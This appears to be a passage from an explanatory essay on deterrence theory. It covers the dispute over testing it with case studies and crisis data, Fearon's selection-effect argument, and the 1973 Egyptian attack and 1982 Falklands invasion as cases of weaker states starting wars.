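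A threat that makes war less attractive to a leader can also make it harder for that leader to give way. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) used a survey experiment in China to test how people would react to a leader's concessions in a territorial dispute. Compared with conceding without such a justification, citing the economic costs of conflict or accepting United Nations mediation raised approval, while backing down in the face of American military threats lowered it, especially among nationalists.

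Later experiments suggest that an opponent can ease this problem. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2022) found that reassurance from the other side reduced public disapproval of a leader who backed down. *Win-Win Deescalation* (John Koo and Quek 2024) found that the Chinese government could reduce disapproval at home for easing a trade war by presenting the outcome as a win, but that this could work less well when the United States also claimed a win. Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles had a related drawback, because Khrushchev could not cite it when people said he had lost.

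Assurances also have to last. In a survey experiment with 2,324 participants, Han described a hypothetical thaw between the United States and China in the South China Sea and varied whether Chinese cooperation was steady, growing, erratic or declining. Americans were markedly less willing to de-escalate when it was erratic or declining. If a government alternates threats with friendly gestures to get the benefit of both, its rival may remember mainly the threats.

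## Whether case studies and crisis counts can refute the theory

The critics support their account of need, bias and provocation mostly with histories of crises and wars, in which deterrence had already failed at least in part. Achen and Snidal thought such histories could not refute rational deterrence theory. The dispute that followed was largely about what counts as a fair test of the theory.

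### Biased samples and unreliable memoirs

Suppose the baker records every driver who parks under her sign. At the end of the year she has ten drivers on her list, all of whom told her they were in a hurry, so she concludes that the sign doesn't work on people in a hurry. But another 990 drivers read the sign and drove on, and she never spoke to them. If half of them were also in a hurry, then 505 hurried drivers saw the sign and only ten parked.

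Achen and Snidal made a similar complaint about the case studies of deterrence, whose procedures they called "so biased as to be useless" as tests. To show that pressure at home or abroad leads to challenges, Lebow would also need to know how many leaders under similar pressure did not challenge their rivals.

A list of failures can still refute some claims. If the baker believed that only hurried drivers parked under her sign, one leisurely driver in the notebook would prove her wrong. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wanted social scientists to look only for necessary conditions like this one, which would avoid the problem of bias. Jervis thought that approach had obvious limitations. The baker wants to know how well her sign works, so she has to find out about the drivers who didn't park.

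Achen and Snidal preferred studies that compare pairs of states whether or not they ever fought. Many such pairs have no quarrel, so these studies underestimate the effect of deterrence, but at least the direction of the error is known. In their example, an alliance with the same superpower appears to make two states 10 per cent less likely to fight each other. If half the pairs in the study never had hostile intentions, the alliance must make the other half 20 per cent less likely to fight, since the whole difference comes from them.

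Achen and Snidal also argued that researchers should discount what leaders say about their own thinking far more than common sense would suggest. If a minister recalls that he never considered the enemy's strength, either he didn't calculate or his memory is wrong, and the recollection alone can't show which. Leaders also have much more reason to mislead than a voter telling a pollster which candidate she prefers. To show how weak such evidence is, Achen and Snidal wrote a hypothetical account of Kennedy's reasoning and warned readers not to take it as support for their theory. Historians also interpret the same records differently, as John Orme did when he disputed Lebow's account of several failures.

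This argument also creates a problem for the theory's defenders. The challenger's *q* is a belief, and if nobody can trust what leaders say about their beliefs, it is hard to check whether *q* was above or below the threshold. Achen and Snidal thought this helped explain why statistical studies concentrate on military power and alliances, which researchers can measure without knowing what leaders believed. Kaufmann's method is a partial answer, since it relies on documents from the time.

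Finally, Achen and Snidal denied that generalisations from cases amount to a theory. They doubted that anyone would arrive at a theory of deterrence by collecting regularities like Galileo's law, which describes how bodies fall but doesn't explain why, as Newton's theory does. This criticism is fair to some of George and Smoke's propositions, but it fits Lebow's work less well. He reported that desperate leaders misjudge their rivals and proposed a mechanism for it, bolstering, that psychologists had studied outside international politics.

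### What the critics replied

George and Smoke doubted that anyone could find universal laws of deterrence, because threats fail for different reasons. A driver might ignore a baker's no-parking sign because he misread it, because his child is bleeding, or because he knows the baker hates arguments. George and Smoke called this equifinality, a term from systems theory for similar outcomes with different causes. They looked instead for contingent generalisations, which hold only under stated conditions. For example, a challenger can sometimes make up for being weaker than the defender by caring more about the outcome.

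They also complained that the deductive theory neglects the many ways a challenger can upset the status quo. A state that is afraid to invade a province may still be able to blockade it. A threat that makes invasion worth −8 might leave a blockade worth 5, and a scholar who checked only for an invasion would record deterrence as a success.

A researcher can keep adding conditions to contingent generalisations until each one describes only one crisis. Sorting fifty crises into ten types leaves an average of five per type, which is too few to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

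Jervis's argument that rational models take beliefs as given also applies to what leaders want. Two scholars could both accept the inequality and still disagree about whether an American threat in early 1962 would have kept Soviet missiles out of Cuba, because one thinks Khrushchev feared losing Cuba and the other thinks he saw a chance for an easy gain. They would need archival evidence to settle the disagreement.

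Jervis also pointed out that the theory is harder to confirm than it looks. Strictly, it implies that a leader chose the best policy available, and a researcher can check this only by estimating how the alternatives would have turned out. Most studies show only that the policy was a sensible way to pursue the leader's goals, which might also have been true of several other policies.

Lebow and Stein thought the theory's defenders could rescue it after any outcome. Suppose a challenger with the base numbers attacks even though all the evidence suggests that it put *q* at 0.95. Attacking was worth −14, so the theory seems to have failed. But a defender can say that the challenger secretly put *q* at 0.8, which makes attacking worth 4, or that it valued the province at 150 rather than 100, which makes attacking worth 7.5, or that it valued the status quo at −20, below the −14 from attacking.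 Each of these might be true, but if the only evidence for it is the attack itself, the theory has explained nothing. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable*, noted that Clinton Fink had made a similar argument about circular reasoning in 1965. They also thought that a theory with enough additions to fit every case would no longer be a theory of deterrence, and Lebow did not expect reformulating the theory to make it fit actual behaviour any better.

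Theorists who explain attacks by a leader's needs can also reason in a circle. Almost every government has some enemies at home and worries abroad, so a historian who knows that a leader attacked can usually find a reason to call that leader desperate. Both camps can avoid this only by measuring motives independently of how the crisis ended.

Downs thought each camp needed the other's methods, and a bias from the earlier example shows why. The challenger started with *q* at 0.6 and saw evidence that should have raised it to 0.9, but raised it only to 0.7, a third of the way. If it always moves a third of the way, even conclusive proof of the defender's resolve will raise *q* only from 0.6 to about 0.733, too low to deter it. But if the defender also increases the damage the challenger would suffer in a war from 60 to 80, attacking is worth about −3 and the challenger holds back. A psychologist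 could discover the bias, but working out how the defender should respond takes a formal model. Downs also mentioned proposals to reduce such biases by changing how governments make decisions, which would make leaders behave more as the theory assumes.

### Thirty-four successes or two

Scholars who study the same crisis often disagree about whether deterrence worked. Achen and Snidal gave the example of the 1958 Quemoy crisis, which Bruce Russett had counted as a success, George and Smoke had counted as a failure, and Lebow had left out because he didn't consider it acute enough.

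In 1990 this became a dispute over an entire data set. Paul Huth and Russett had collected 58 cases since 1885 of extended immediate deterrence, in which a challenger threatens one state and another state threatens to defend it. They counted 34 successes, or 59 per cent. Lebow and Stein reviewed 67 cases from two versions of the collection. They and their students coded the cases independently and then met to resolve their differences. They accepted only ten as genuine.

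Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traces how their count of successes changed. At first they found three successes and eight failures, counting the Munich crisis of 1938 as two encounters. They later counted Munich as a single failure, which left two successes in ten cases. The United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and Egypt kept Israel from attacking Syria in May 1967.

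Huth and Russett rejected both of the cases that Lebow and Stein accepted as deterrence successes. In one, the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid to Turkey, not to use force. In the other, Israel attacked Syria within weeks. If Huth and Russett were right about these two cases, and Lebow and Stein were right to reject the rest, then no one had identified a deterrence success in a period of about ninety years.

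Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what extended immediate deterrence is, but not on how to tell whether a challenger meant to attack and a defender meant to fight. Huth and Russett judged this by behaviour. They included a case if the challenger's political or military leaders were at least considering force and had shown it visibly, such as by making a public threat or moving troops. Lebow and Stein wanted persuasive evidence of serious intentions. They pointed out that governments move troops for many reasons, and they relied more on documents and the judgement of historians.

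Lebow and Stein disagreed with Huth and Russett about whether the Soviet Union posed a military threat to Turkey in 1946. Lebow and Stein cited historians who regarded Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic and who presented evidence that the Turks did too. Huth and Russett replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) that British intelligence reports from March 1946 described Soviet military movements consistent with a possible attack. They considered how the Turks and Americans interpreted these movements irrelevant to whether there had been a threat.

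Each rule has a serious weakness. Under Huth and Russett's rule, an attacker's bluff can count as a success for the defender. Lebow and Stein thought Iraq was probably bluffing when it threatened Kuwait in 1961, in which case Britain's threat may have prevented nothing. Huth and Russett evidently saw the problem, since they dropped some earlier cases when new evidence indicated that the supposed attacker had never intended to attack.

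Lebow and Stein's rule of counting only challengers who seriously intended to attack makes successes hard to find. An invasion leaves plenty of evidence of intent, but a government that gives up the idea early may leave almost none. Lebow and Stein also required the defender to demonstrate its resolve. Huth and Russett objected that this confuses an attempt to deter with something that is supposed to make the attempt succeed. They thought studying only serious challengers was reasonable for finding out whether strong motives distort a leader's judgement, but not for finding out how often threats work.

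The scholars also disagreed about when deterrence becomes compellence. Syrian forces entered Jordan in 1970 and withdrew after Israel threatened to intervene. Lebow and Stein called this compellence, because the attack had already begun. Huth and Russett called it successful deterrence, because the fighting had not passed their threshold of 200 to 250 deaths.

Everyone in the debate found Munich hard to classify. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France discouraged him by hinting at war and by giving him the Sudetenland. Fearon argues that the traditional theory can't be used to judge whether this was a success, because it covers only whether the challenger attacks and leaves out what it gains by bargaining, the subject of Fearon's 1995 theory of war. A threat can also be useful when no attack is coming, because without it the threatened state might have given in without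 a fight. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which presents a later data set covering 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. This is more accurate than forcing Munich into either category, though a scholar still has to decide how large a concession turns a success into a compromise.

### Why credible threats can have the worse record

Fearon attributed the dispute over coding to an assumption both pairs of scholars made, that more credible threats should succeed more often in crises. He argued that if states are rational, such threats should succeed less often.

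Fearon's explanation starts before the crisis, with the challenger's decision whether to make a threat. In his model, the defender then decides whether to answer with a threat of its own, the challenger decides whether to go ahead, and the defender decides whether to fight. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A half-hearted challenger will therefore avoid starting a crisis with a defender it expects to stand firm, but it may threaten a defender that seems weak and back down if it meets resistance.

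Suppose two defenders each face 100 possible challengers, and everyone thinks the first defender is much more likely to fight than the second.

| | Highly credible defender | Less credible defender |
|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 90 | 40 |
| Challenge, then back down | 3 | 48 |
| Challenge, then attack | 7 | 12 |
| Share of crises that end in attack | 70% | 20% |

The highly credible defender suffers fewer attacks, so its credibility is useful. But only ten determined states challenge it, and once they have done so it has little chance of stopping them. A scholar who studied only the crises would see the credible defender's threats fail 70 per cent of the time and the other defender's fail 20 per cent of the time, and might conclude that credibility is useless or even harmful.

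Two scholars could disagree over these same numbers much as Lebow and Stein disagreed with Huth and Russett in 1990. The first counts both defenders' crises and finds 51 successes in 70, or 73 per cent. If the second excludes the less credible defender's crises because its threats weren't serious, only ten crises remain, three of them successes. Fearon thinks Lebow and Stein did much the same to Huth and Russett's data. They kept the cases in which both sides' threats were most believable, where a rational challenger is least likely to back down.

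### The evidence for selection

This distortion is a selection effect, which arises when the choices that produce the cases also affect their outcomes. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) tests for it using Huth and Russett's 58 cases. An alliance is a public sign, before any crisis, that the defender may fight, so it should discourage most challengers and leave only the determined ones. Among the crises that do occur, alliances should therefore be associated with failed deterrence. New evidence during a crisis that the defender will fight should be associated with success, because the challenger hadn't taken it into account when deciding to issue the challenge.

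As Fearon's argument predicts, deterrence failed more often when the defender was allied with the state it was protecting or geographically close to it. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender supplied that state with arms, which also fits the argument because arms supplies turned out to predict that the defender would not fight. Trade did not fit, because defenders were more likely to fight for states they traded with heavily, but their threats on behalf of those states were also more likely to succeed.

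The effect of military strength was more complicated. In 19 of the 58 crises, the balance of troops that each side could mobilise quickly was better than average for the defender, and the defender's threat succeeded in 16 of them. In the other 39 crises, only 18 threats succeeded. Challengers must have had a good idea of the balance before they made their own threats, so the weak ones can't have backed down just because they realised they would lose. Fearon suggests that weak states challenge strong ones mainly over things that the strong ones may not care about. Guatemala, for example, threatened Belize in 1975 and 1977, and could reasonably have wondered whether Britain would bother to defend it. Britain's response gave Guatemala new information about whether it would.

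In July 1914, the challengers, Austria and Germany, faced threats from Serbia, Russia and Britain, and the least believable threat, Britain's, seems to have had the most effect. Austrian and German leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight, but its mobilisation did nothing to stop them. According to his assistant's diary, Bethmann Hollweg thought there was at least an even chance that Russia would fight too. When Russia began to mobilise, he soon believed it was serious, but he had accepted that risk from the start. British intervention seemed less likely. Even after a warning from Grey reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, the Germans weren't sure that Britain would fight, but Bethmann cabled Vienna twice that night to urge restraint.

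Fearon calls this evidence supportive rather than decisive. Trachtenberg attributes Bethmann's change of mind to news from Russia, not to the British warning, and nobody can know whether an earlier warning would have worked.

Fearon also compares 1914 with a dispute in 1903, when Germany used warships to press Venezuela to pay its debts. German diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and did not expect the United States to object. When Roosevelt concentrated his fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration. The move was not strong evidence that he would go to war, but Germany had little reason to run even a small risk of war with the United States over the debts.

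### What remains of each side's evidence

If Fearon is right, Lebow and Stein's low success rate doesn't show that challengers are irrational, because rational challengers would also produce a low rate. The remaining evidence is Lebow's finding that challengers in brinkmanship crises expected the defender to back down.

But selection can also produce a sample full of overconfident leaders. In the earlier example of a hundred challengers whose errors about a resolute defender were evenly balanced, only the fifty who had underestimated *q* attacked. A historian who studied those fifty would find the same mistake in every case and might call it wishful thinking. To tell whether the leaders were biased or just unlucky, the historian would have to study those who held back as well, or trace how each leader responded to good and bad news, as Kaufmann did.

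Fearon's argument is just as damaging to Huth and Russett. Their 34 successes can't show how often threats prevent challenges, because a threat that prevents a challenge never enters the data. Their statistical model classified 84 per cent of the outcomes correctly, whereas guessing "success" every time would have got 59 per cent right. But a variable can help predict how crises end without having the effect on deterrence that the theory gives it. Signorino and Tarar add that standard statistical models of this type don't account for how each side anticipates the other's choices, which can bias the results much as leaving out an important variable would.

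Fearon's selection argument can be tested, though it may look like one more way to rescue the theory after the fact. His result on alliances was not a surprise, because Huth and Russett had already found in 1984 that alliances went with failure, and had briefly suggested selection as the reason. But his argument also implies that every other sign of interest that challengers can see in advance should go with failure, and the evidence on trade counts against this. Lebow and Stein's complaint about a theory that fits any outcome therefore does not apply to this version.

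Other scholars wanted to stop arguing about successes and failures. Harvey, in *Rational Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1995), thought the dispute had become counterproductive because each side could produce evidence for its own reading of events. He tested a wider range of the theory's predictions on 28 crises involving the superpowers. Seven of the nine most threatening crises involved minimal violence, as expected if danger made leaders careful. He also tested the prediction that direct confrontations between two nuclear powers should end in compromise or stalemate, but only four of eleven did.

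### Following one rivalry for decades

Lebow and Stein suggested studying relationships over long periods, and Huth and Russett replied that they agreed and had been doing so for two years. If a researcher records what two rivals did in every month or year, the data include the quiet periods as well as the crises.

Lieberman (1995), in *Deterrence Theory: Success or Failure in Arab-Israeli Wars?*, applied this approach to Egypt and Israel from 1948 to 1977. Egypt began the War of Attrition along the Suez Canal in March 1969. Janice Gross Stein had treated the war as a clear failure of deterrence, because Egypt was the weaker side and every intelligence service involved knew it. Lieberman objected that she had looked at only one moment in a much longer process.

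Lieberman counts eleven years of successful deterrence after the 1956 war, but only two and a half months after Israel's victory in June 1967. That September, Egypt began shelling Israeli positions, and in October it sank an Israeli destroyer. Israel attacked Egyptian oil installations, and the front was quiet for about a year. Egypt resumed the shelling in September 1968, Israel retaliated again, and four quiet months followed before the War of Attrition began in March 1969. A data set with one entry for that war would miss both periods of quiet.

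Lieberman concluded that leaders go to war when they are uncertain about a defender's strength or will, and that they stop once the defender removes that uncertainty, even if they are still under pressure at home. Weakness may lead them to attack, but only when they also have an opportunity. He also concluded that a state may have to fight wars to acquire the reputation that prevents later ones.

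A long history is better evidence than a single crisis, but it doesn't settle what caused the periods of quiet. The second lull after Israeli retaliation was much shorter than the first, which a critic could take as a sign that retaliation was losing its effect. By 1977, Egypt was also moving towards a peace that would return the Sinai, so it had less reason to fight as well as less hope of winning. And if each war counts as a lesson that makes the next threat more credible, a defender of the theory can treat almost any failure of deterrence as progress. Long rivalries are also a selected sample, because two states become known as enduring rivals only if their threats keep failing to settle the quarrel.

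## Two wars begun by the weaker side: Egypt 1973 and the Falklands 1982

Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Both attackers were weaker than their opponents, and both were losing when the fighting stopped. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein saw both wars as challenges driven by need, while their critics thought the attackers had acted on an opportunity. T. V. Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994) covers six wars started by weaker states, including these two.

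### Egypt between 1967 and 1973

In June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt, and its troops dug in along the eastern bank of the Suez Canal. The canal closed to shipping, which cost Egypt the tolls. The War of Attrition failed to dislodge the Israelis and ended with a ceasefire in August 1970. Egypt used the first nights of the ceasefire to bring Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles up to the canal. President Gamal Abdel Nasser died the next month, and Anwar Sadat succeeded him.

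In February 1971, Sadat offered to reopen the canal if Israel pulled back part of the way, but no agreement followed. He called 1971 the "year of decision", but the year passed without a war. In July 1972, he sent home thousands of Soviet military advisers. That October, he told his commanders to prepare to fight with the weapons they had, and dismissed his war minister, who thought those weapons were inadequate. Early in 1973, his adviser Hafez Ismail warned Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that war would come unless diplomacy made progress. That spring, Egypt's forces seemed ready to attack and Israel called up some of its reserves, but no attack came.

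On 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked together. Egyptian engineers used high-pressure hoses to cut gaps in the sand wall Israel had built along the canal, and five infantry divisions crossed within a day. Egypt's planners had prepared for thousands of deaths in the crossing, but only a few hundred men died. The troops stopped a few miles into Sinai, where the missiles on the other bank could still protect them from Israeli aircraft, and they repelled a counterattack on 8 October.

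Syria was soon losing on its own front. To help it, Sadat ordered his tanks further east on 14 October, beyond the missiles' cover and against the advice of his chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly. Egypt lost about 250 tanks that day. The Israelis then crossed the canal westward, and by the time the fighting stopped, they had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. But in January 1974 Israel agreed to withdraw from the canal, and in 1979 it signed a peace treaty that returned Sinai to Egypt.

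### Sadat's need

In her chapter on Egypt in *Psychology and Deterrence*, Stein identified five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered attacking Israel. They attacked in March 1969 and October 1973, and held back the other three times. This is a better design than that of most of the case studies Achen and Snidal criticised, which covered only failures of deterrence.

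Stein found that on all five occasions the leaders thought mainly about their own needs. They felt they had to recover Sinai before the United States and the Soviet Union, whose relations were improving, came to accept the status quo. They also worried about discontent at home. Students demonstrated in January 1972 over Sadat's failure to act, and shortly before the war he told his national security council that the economy had fallen "below zero". The leaders gave much less thought to what Israel had at stake and how it was likely to respond.

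In the model's terms, *S*, the value of leaving things alone, was low and falling. Sadat did not doubt that Israel would fight, so *q* was close to 1, and he knew that Israel's forces were better than his. Lebow and Stein argued in the symposium that leaders sometimes calculate as deterrence theories expect but act contrary to the theories' predictions. Sadat is a good example if the prediction is that a stronger state with a believable threat won't be attacked.

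Need does not explain the timing of the attack very well, though. Sadat already found the status quo intolerable in 1971, but he didn't attack that year or the next. His restraint is evidence that Israel's military strength could deter even a desperate government for a while. Stein could reply that Sadat's position was getting worse every year, as the economy declined and his unkept promises made him look foolish. But Egypt's plans and weapons were also improving, so the dates alone can't show which change mattered more.

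### A war small enough to win

In *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, Doran argues that Sadat learned from Nasser's defeats that Egypt lacked the power to defeat Israel. He therefore looked for a war that Egypt didn't have to win outright. In his memoirs, Sadat recalled telling Nasser that if Egypt could take back even four inches of Sinai and hold them, the whole situation would change.

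John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) explains how such a war can appeal to a weaker state. Mearsheimer thought deterrence usually holds when an attacker expects a long war of attrition and usually fails when it expects a quick blitzkrieg victory with few losses. An attacker may also choose a limited-aims strategy, seizing some territory by surprise and then going on the defensive. The defender must then give up the territory or suffer heavy losses trying to retake it. The attacker's main risk is that the defender will accept those losses and fight the long war the attacker had hoped to avoid.

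Israel was a promising target for this strategy because most of its soldiers were reservists, who needed time to mobilise and whose absence from work hurt the economy. Only a few hundred soldiers held the forts along the canal. Israel's greatest advantage was its air force, so Shazly planned to advance only as far as the missiles could protect his troops.

A limited war could make sense when a larger one did not. Since Sadat expected Israel to fight, attacking was worth *pV* − *c*. Suppose retaking all of Sinai would be worth 100 to him, with a 5 per cent chance of success and a cost of 60. Suppose also that a foothold across the canal would be worth 50, because it would force the great powers to take up Egypt's case, with a 60 per cent chance of success and a cost of 40.

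| | Value | If the status quo is tolerable (*S* = 0) | If it is not (*S* = −30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retake all of Sinai | 5 − 60 = −55 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Seize a foothold | 30 − 40 = −10 | Hold back | Attack |

This challenger attacks only if it has both a pressing need and a workable plan. That fits the view of Lieberman, who also argued that political pressure does not make leaders misjudge the military balance.

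The numbers support him on this point too. With *S* at −30, seizing a foothold is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, so Sadat didn't need to exaggerate his chances. His planners were also too pessimistic about the crossing, whereas wishful thinking would have made them too optimistic. Political pressure seems more likely to have distorted the order of 14 October, but Sadat may have known that the advance was risky and thought he couldn't abandon his ally.

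Sadat was also lucky. If the United States had not pressed Israel to let supplies through to the Third Army, Egypt might have lost it, and historians would probably have called his plan reckless. Still, he had reason to expect the superpowers to stop the war before either of their clients was completely defeated.

Paul found that weaker states are more likely to attack when they have a limited-aims strategy, a temporary advantage in offensive weapons and support from a great power, and when an insecure or militaristic group is in charge. Soviet anti-tank missiles helped Egypt's infantry survive in Sinai, and Sadat could expect more Soviet arms once the war began. Paul's account is a compromise between rational deterrence theory and its psychological critics, because it treats political insecurity as one of several conditions.

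John Orme's *Deterrence Failures* (1987) challenges the psychological reading more directly. Orme re-examined failures that Lebow and others had blamed on the challenger's needs and misjudgements, and argued that the defenders had often left real doubt about their strength or resolve. By this reasoning, Egypt had grounds to doubt that Israel could hold the canal bank on the first day, even though Israel could credibly threaten to win a war.

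Orme's argument is persuasive about Egypt, because Shazly planned to exploit that weakness before the war, but less persuasive as a general answer to Lebow. Every defender is weak somewhere, so a scholar who knows where the attack came can always find a gap in the defences.

Lieberman worried that if Lebow and Stein were right, some states could not be deterred by any threat. Egypt was not one of them, because with these numbers Israel could have prevented the attack by reducing the chance of a successful crossing to below 20 per cent, perhaps by keeping more troops near the canal. Its partial mobilisation in the spring of 1973 may have had this effect. But Sadat had other reasons to wait, including Syria's wish for more time to prepare.

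### What Israel and the United States missed

Israelis call their government's main mistake "the konzeptzia", or the concept. According to Makovsky (2023), this was the belief that Egypt would not start a war it was certain to lose, because Israel had better weapons and the Soviet Union was refusing to supply Egypt with its most advanced ones. Israeli military intelligence thought Egypt would wait until it could strike Israel's airfields.

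This was a deterrence argument, and it correctly implied that Egypt would not try to reconquer Sinai. The analysts had worked out the top row of the table and neglected the bottom row. They needed to know that Sadat would settle for a foothold and that he found the status quo unbearable, but they didn't need a different theory of how he made decisions.

Confidence in deterrence also made diplomacy seem less urgent. Quandt (2023) writes that Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to consider a political alternative because she was convinced that Israel could easily defeat Egypt if deterrence failed. Kissinger was equally confident. Makovsky quotes the diplomat Martin Indyk, who thought Kissinger suffered from "a failure of imagination" because he saw Sadat as a "buffoon" who couldn't use force and would be worse off if he did.

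These beliefs suited people who did not want to make concessions, so they may have been motivated by that reluctance. But Israel had beaten Egypt easily in 1967, and several predicted wars had not happened, so someone with no stake might have believed the same things.

Kissinger later said that Western analysts could not understand how it might be rational for Arabs to start an unwinnable war to restore their self-respect. Rezk disputes this in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, using declassified documents and interviews with former diplomats and intelligence officers. Rezk argues that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions very well, and that their misconceptions about Egypt's military capability mattered more. If so, they understood *S* fairly well but underestimated *p*, the chance that an Egyptian attack would succeed. This supports the critics'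 view that Sadat had a real opportunity, and suggests it was better than most outsiders thought.

In September 2023, for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war, the Israel State Archives opened a large collection of government papers. That month the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, published a history with new material on Ashraf Marwan, Nasser's son-in-law, who spied for Israel and warned it the night before the attack. These releases are most useful for explaining how Israeli leaders handled warnings. Egypt has kept most of its own records closed, so historians still depend heavily on memoirs by Sadat and his generals, which Achen and Snidal would advise against giving much weight.

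On the morning of 6 October, Meir decided against striking first and asked the Americans to assure Egypt and Syria that Israel had no plans to attack. By then she had no time to deter them with a new threat, so immediate deterrence played almost no part in October. Israel had relied on general deterrence, backed by its record in 1967, and Sadat believed the threat.

### The Falklands before 1982

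Britain has ruled the Falklands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, since 1833. They lie about 300 miles from Argentina and 8,000 miles from Britain. In 1982 fewer than 2,000 people lived there, and they wanted to remain British.

A junta of the heads of Argentina's army, navy and air force took power in 1976. By late 1981, the country was in a deep recession, with inflation above 100 per cent, and the armed forces were quarrelling among themselves. General Leopoldo Galtieri became president that December with the backing of the navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, who was determined to recover the Falklands.

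The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), known as the Franks Report, is the official British inquiry into how the war began. It found signs that Galtieri's government wanted a settlement by January 1983, the 150th anniversary of British occupation. In January 1982, Argentina called for talks that would lead to recognition of its sovereignty within a year. The two governments met in New York in February without resolving anything.

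On 19 March, a party of Argentine scrap merchants landed without permission on South Georgia, a remote British island east of the Falklands. Britain sent the naval patrol ship HMS *Endurance* to remove them, and Argentina sent marines to protect them. Argentina's invasion fleet sailed on 28 March and captured the Falklands on 2 April. Britain sent a naval task force, which retook the islands by 14 June. About 650 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders died, and Galtieri fell from power within days of Argentina's surrender.

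### What Britain had signalled

Successive British governments publicly said they would defend the islands, but they also gave Argentina many reasons to doubt it. In 1967, Britain told Argentina that it was prepared to cede sovereignty under certain conditions, provided the islanders' wishes were respected. That year it also decided to withdraw the frigate it kept in the South Atlantic. Britain responded mildly after Argentina established a presence on Southern Thule, another British island, in 1976. It also sold Argentina arms and helped train its military personnel. It rejected a proposal to extend the islands' runway, and in 1981 it passed a law that denied full citizenship to some of the islanders.

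By 1981, Britain was also planning to reduce its surface fleet, sell the aircraft carrier *Invincible* and withdraw *Endurance*, the only naval ship it regularly kept in the area. The foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, repeatedly asked the defence secretary, John Nott, to keep *Endurance* in service. The Franks committee accepted that the ship had little military value but thought the government should have reversed the decision, because press and intelligence reports showed that Argentines had noticed the planned withdrawal.

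A speech published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation defends the government's record by noting that *Endurance* was there when the invasion happened and that "she was not a deterrent". One lightly armed ship could not have stopped the invasion, but the plan to withdraw it could still have lowered the junta's estimate of *q*, the chance that Britain would fight for the islands.

British leaders had few good choices. They did not want to pay for a garrison large enough to repel an invasion, and Parliament and the islanders opposed the main compromise, which was to transfer sovereignty to Argentina and lease the islands back. In September 1981, Carrington told colleagues that unless the islanders changed their minds, the government could only try to keep the talks going. The cabinet's defence committee did not meet to discuss the Falklands until 1 April 1982, the day before the invasion.

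In his chapter on the Falklands in *Psychology and Deterrence*, Lebow argued that the British were deceiving themselves as well as the Argentines. Since they could neither defend the islands properly nor give them up, they were under pressure to believe that Argentina would keep negotiating. Foreign Office officials did expect Argentina to start by withdrawing services from the islands and increasing diplomatic pressure, and to take no military action before the second half of the year. But the Franks committee found that intelligence supported these expectations, so they may have been reasonable as well as convenient.

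The committee concluded that nobody could have foreseen the invasion and cleared the government of blame. The inquiry has been controversial ever since and has been described as "a classic establishment job" (MercoPress, 2022). The committee's own evidence supports a harsher judgement. Even if nobody could have predicted an attack on 2 April, the government knew that it was running out of things to offer Argentina and that the islands were almost undefended.

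### Was it a diversionary war?

On 30 March, thousands of Argentines demonstrated against the government's economic policies, and the police violently suppressed the protest. Three days later, crowds in the same city cheered Galtieri for taking the islands. The contrast helps explain why the Falklands became the standard example of a diversionary war, one that a government starts to distract people from problems at home or unite them behind it.

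The diversionary argument is a version of Lebow and Stein's account of need, with the need coming from domestic politics. It assumes that foreign conflict makes a government more popular, and that leaders know this and act on it. But a lost war usually has the opposite effect, so a government seeking popularity should prefer an opponent that will give in quickly. A diversionary motive can therefore explain why the junta wanted a success, but not why it expected one in the Falklands.

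The timing is also a problem for the argument. The Franks committee thought the junta decided to invade very late, probably on 31 March or 1 April, and that the demonstrations were a factor. But Lawrence Freedman and Virginia Gamba-Stonehouse, in *Signals of War* (1990), date the decision to 26 March, before the largest demonstration. In their account, the junta had been preparing for a possible invasion later in the year and acted early because of South Georgia. It feared that Britain would respond to the incident by sending more forces to the area, which might make an easy landing impossible.

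A secret report that reached London on 1 April indicated that Argentina's military leaders had decided to invade unless Britain made a suitable offer by the end of the week. The junta may therefore have made a conditional decision on 26 March and confirmed it on 1 April, which would reconcile the two accounts. The demonstrations could then have made it harder to call off the invasion, but they can't have been the reason for launching the fleet.

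M. Taylor Fravel's *The Limits of Diversion* (2010) examines the Falklands War because it should be among the easiest cases for the diversionary argument. Fravel found little evidence that the junta had invaded mainly to distract the public. He thought the dispute over the islands and the fear of losing the chance to recover them explained the decision better. Argentina had wanted the islands for generations, and the Franks committee thought they had probably become more attractive because Argentina's quarrel with Chile over three islands in the Beagle Channel was going badly.

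A weaker version of the argument survives this criticism. In 1992, Jack Levy and Lily Vakili argued that authoritarian governments may use foreign conflict to hold the ruling group together as well as to win over the public. Galtieri depended on officers from three rival services, and recovering the Malvinas was one of the few things they all wanted. This motive would have existed in December 1981, months before the demonstrations. This version is harder to test, because officers who wanted the islands for their own sake would have acted in much the same way.

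### Why the junta expected Britain to give way

Soon after the invasion, Galtieri told the journalist Oriana Fallaci that he had considered a British military response scarcely possible. Evidence from before the invasion supports his claim. On 30 March, London received an intelligence report that the Argentine services thought Britain might send naval reinforcements but probably wouldn't.

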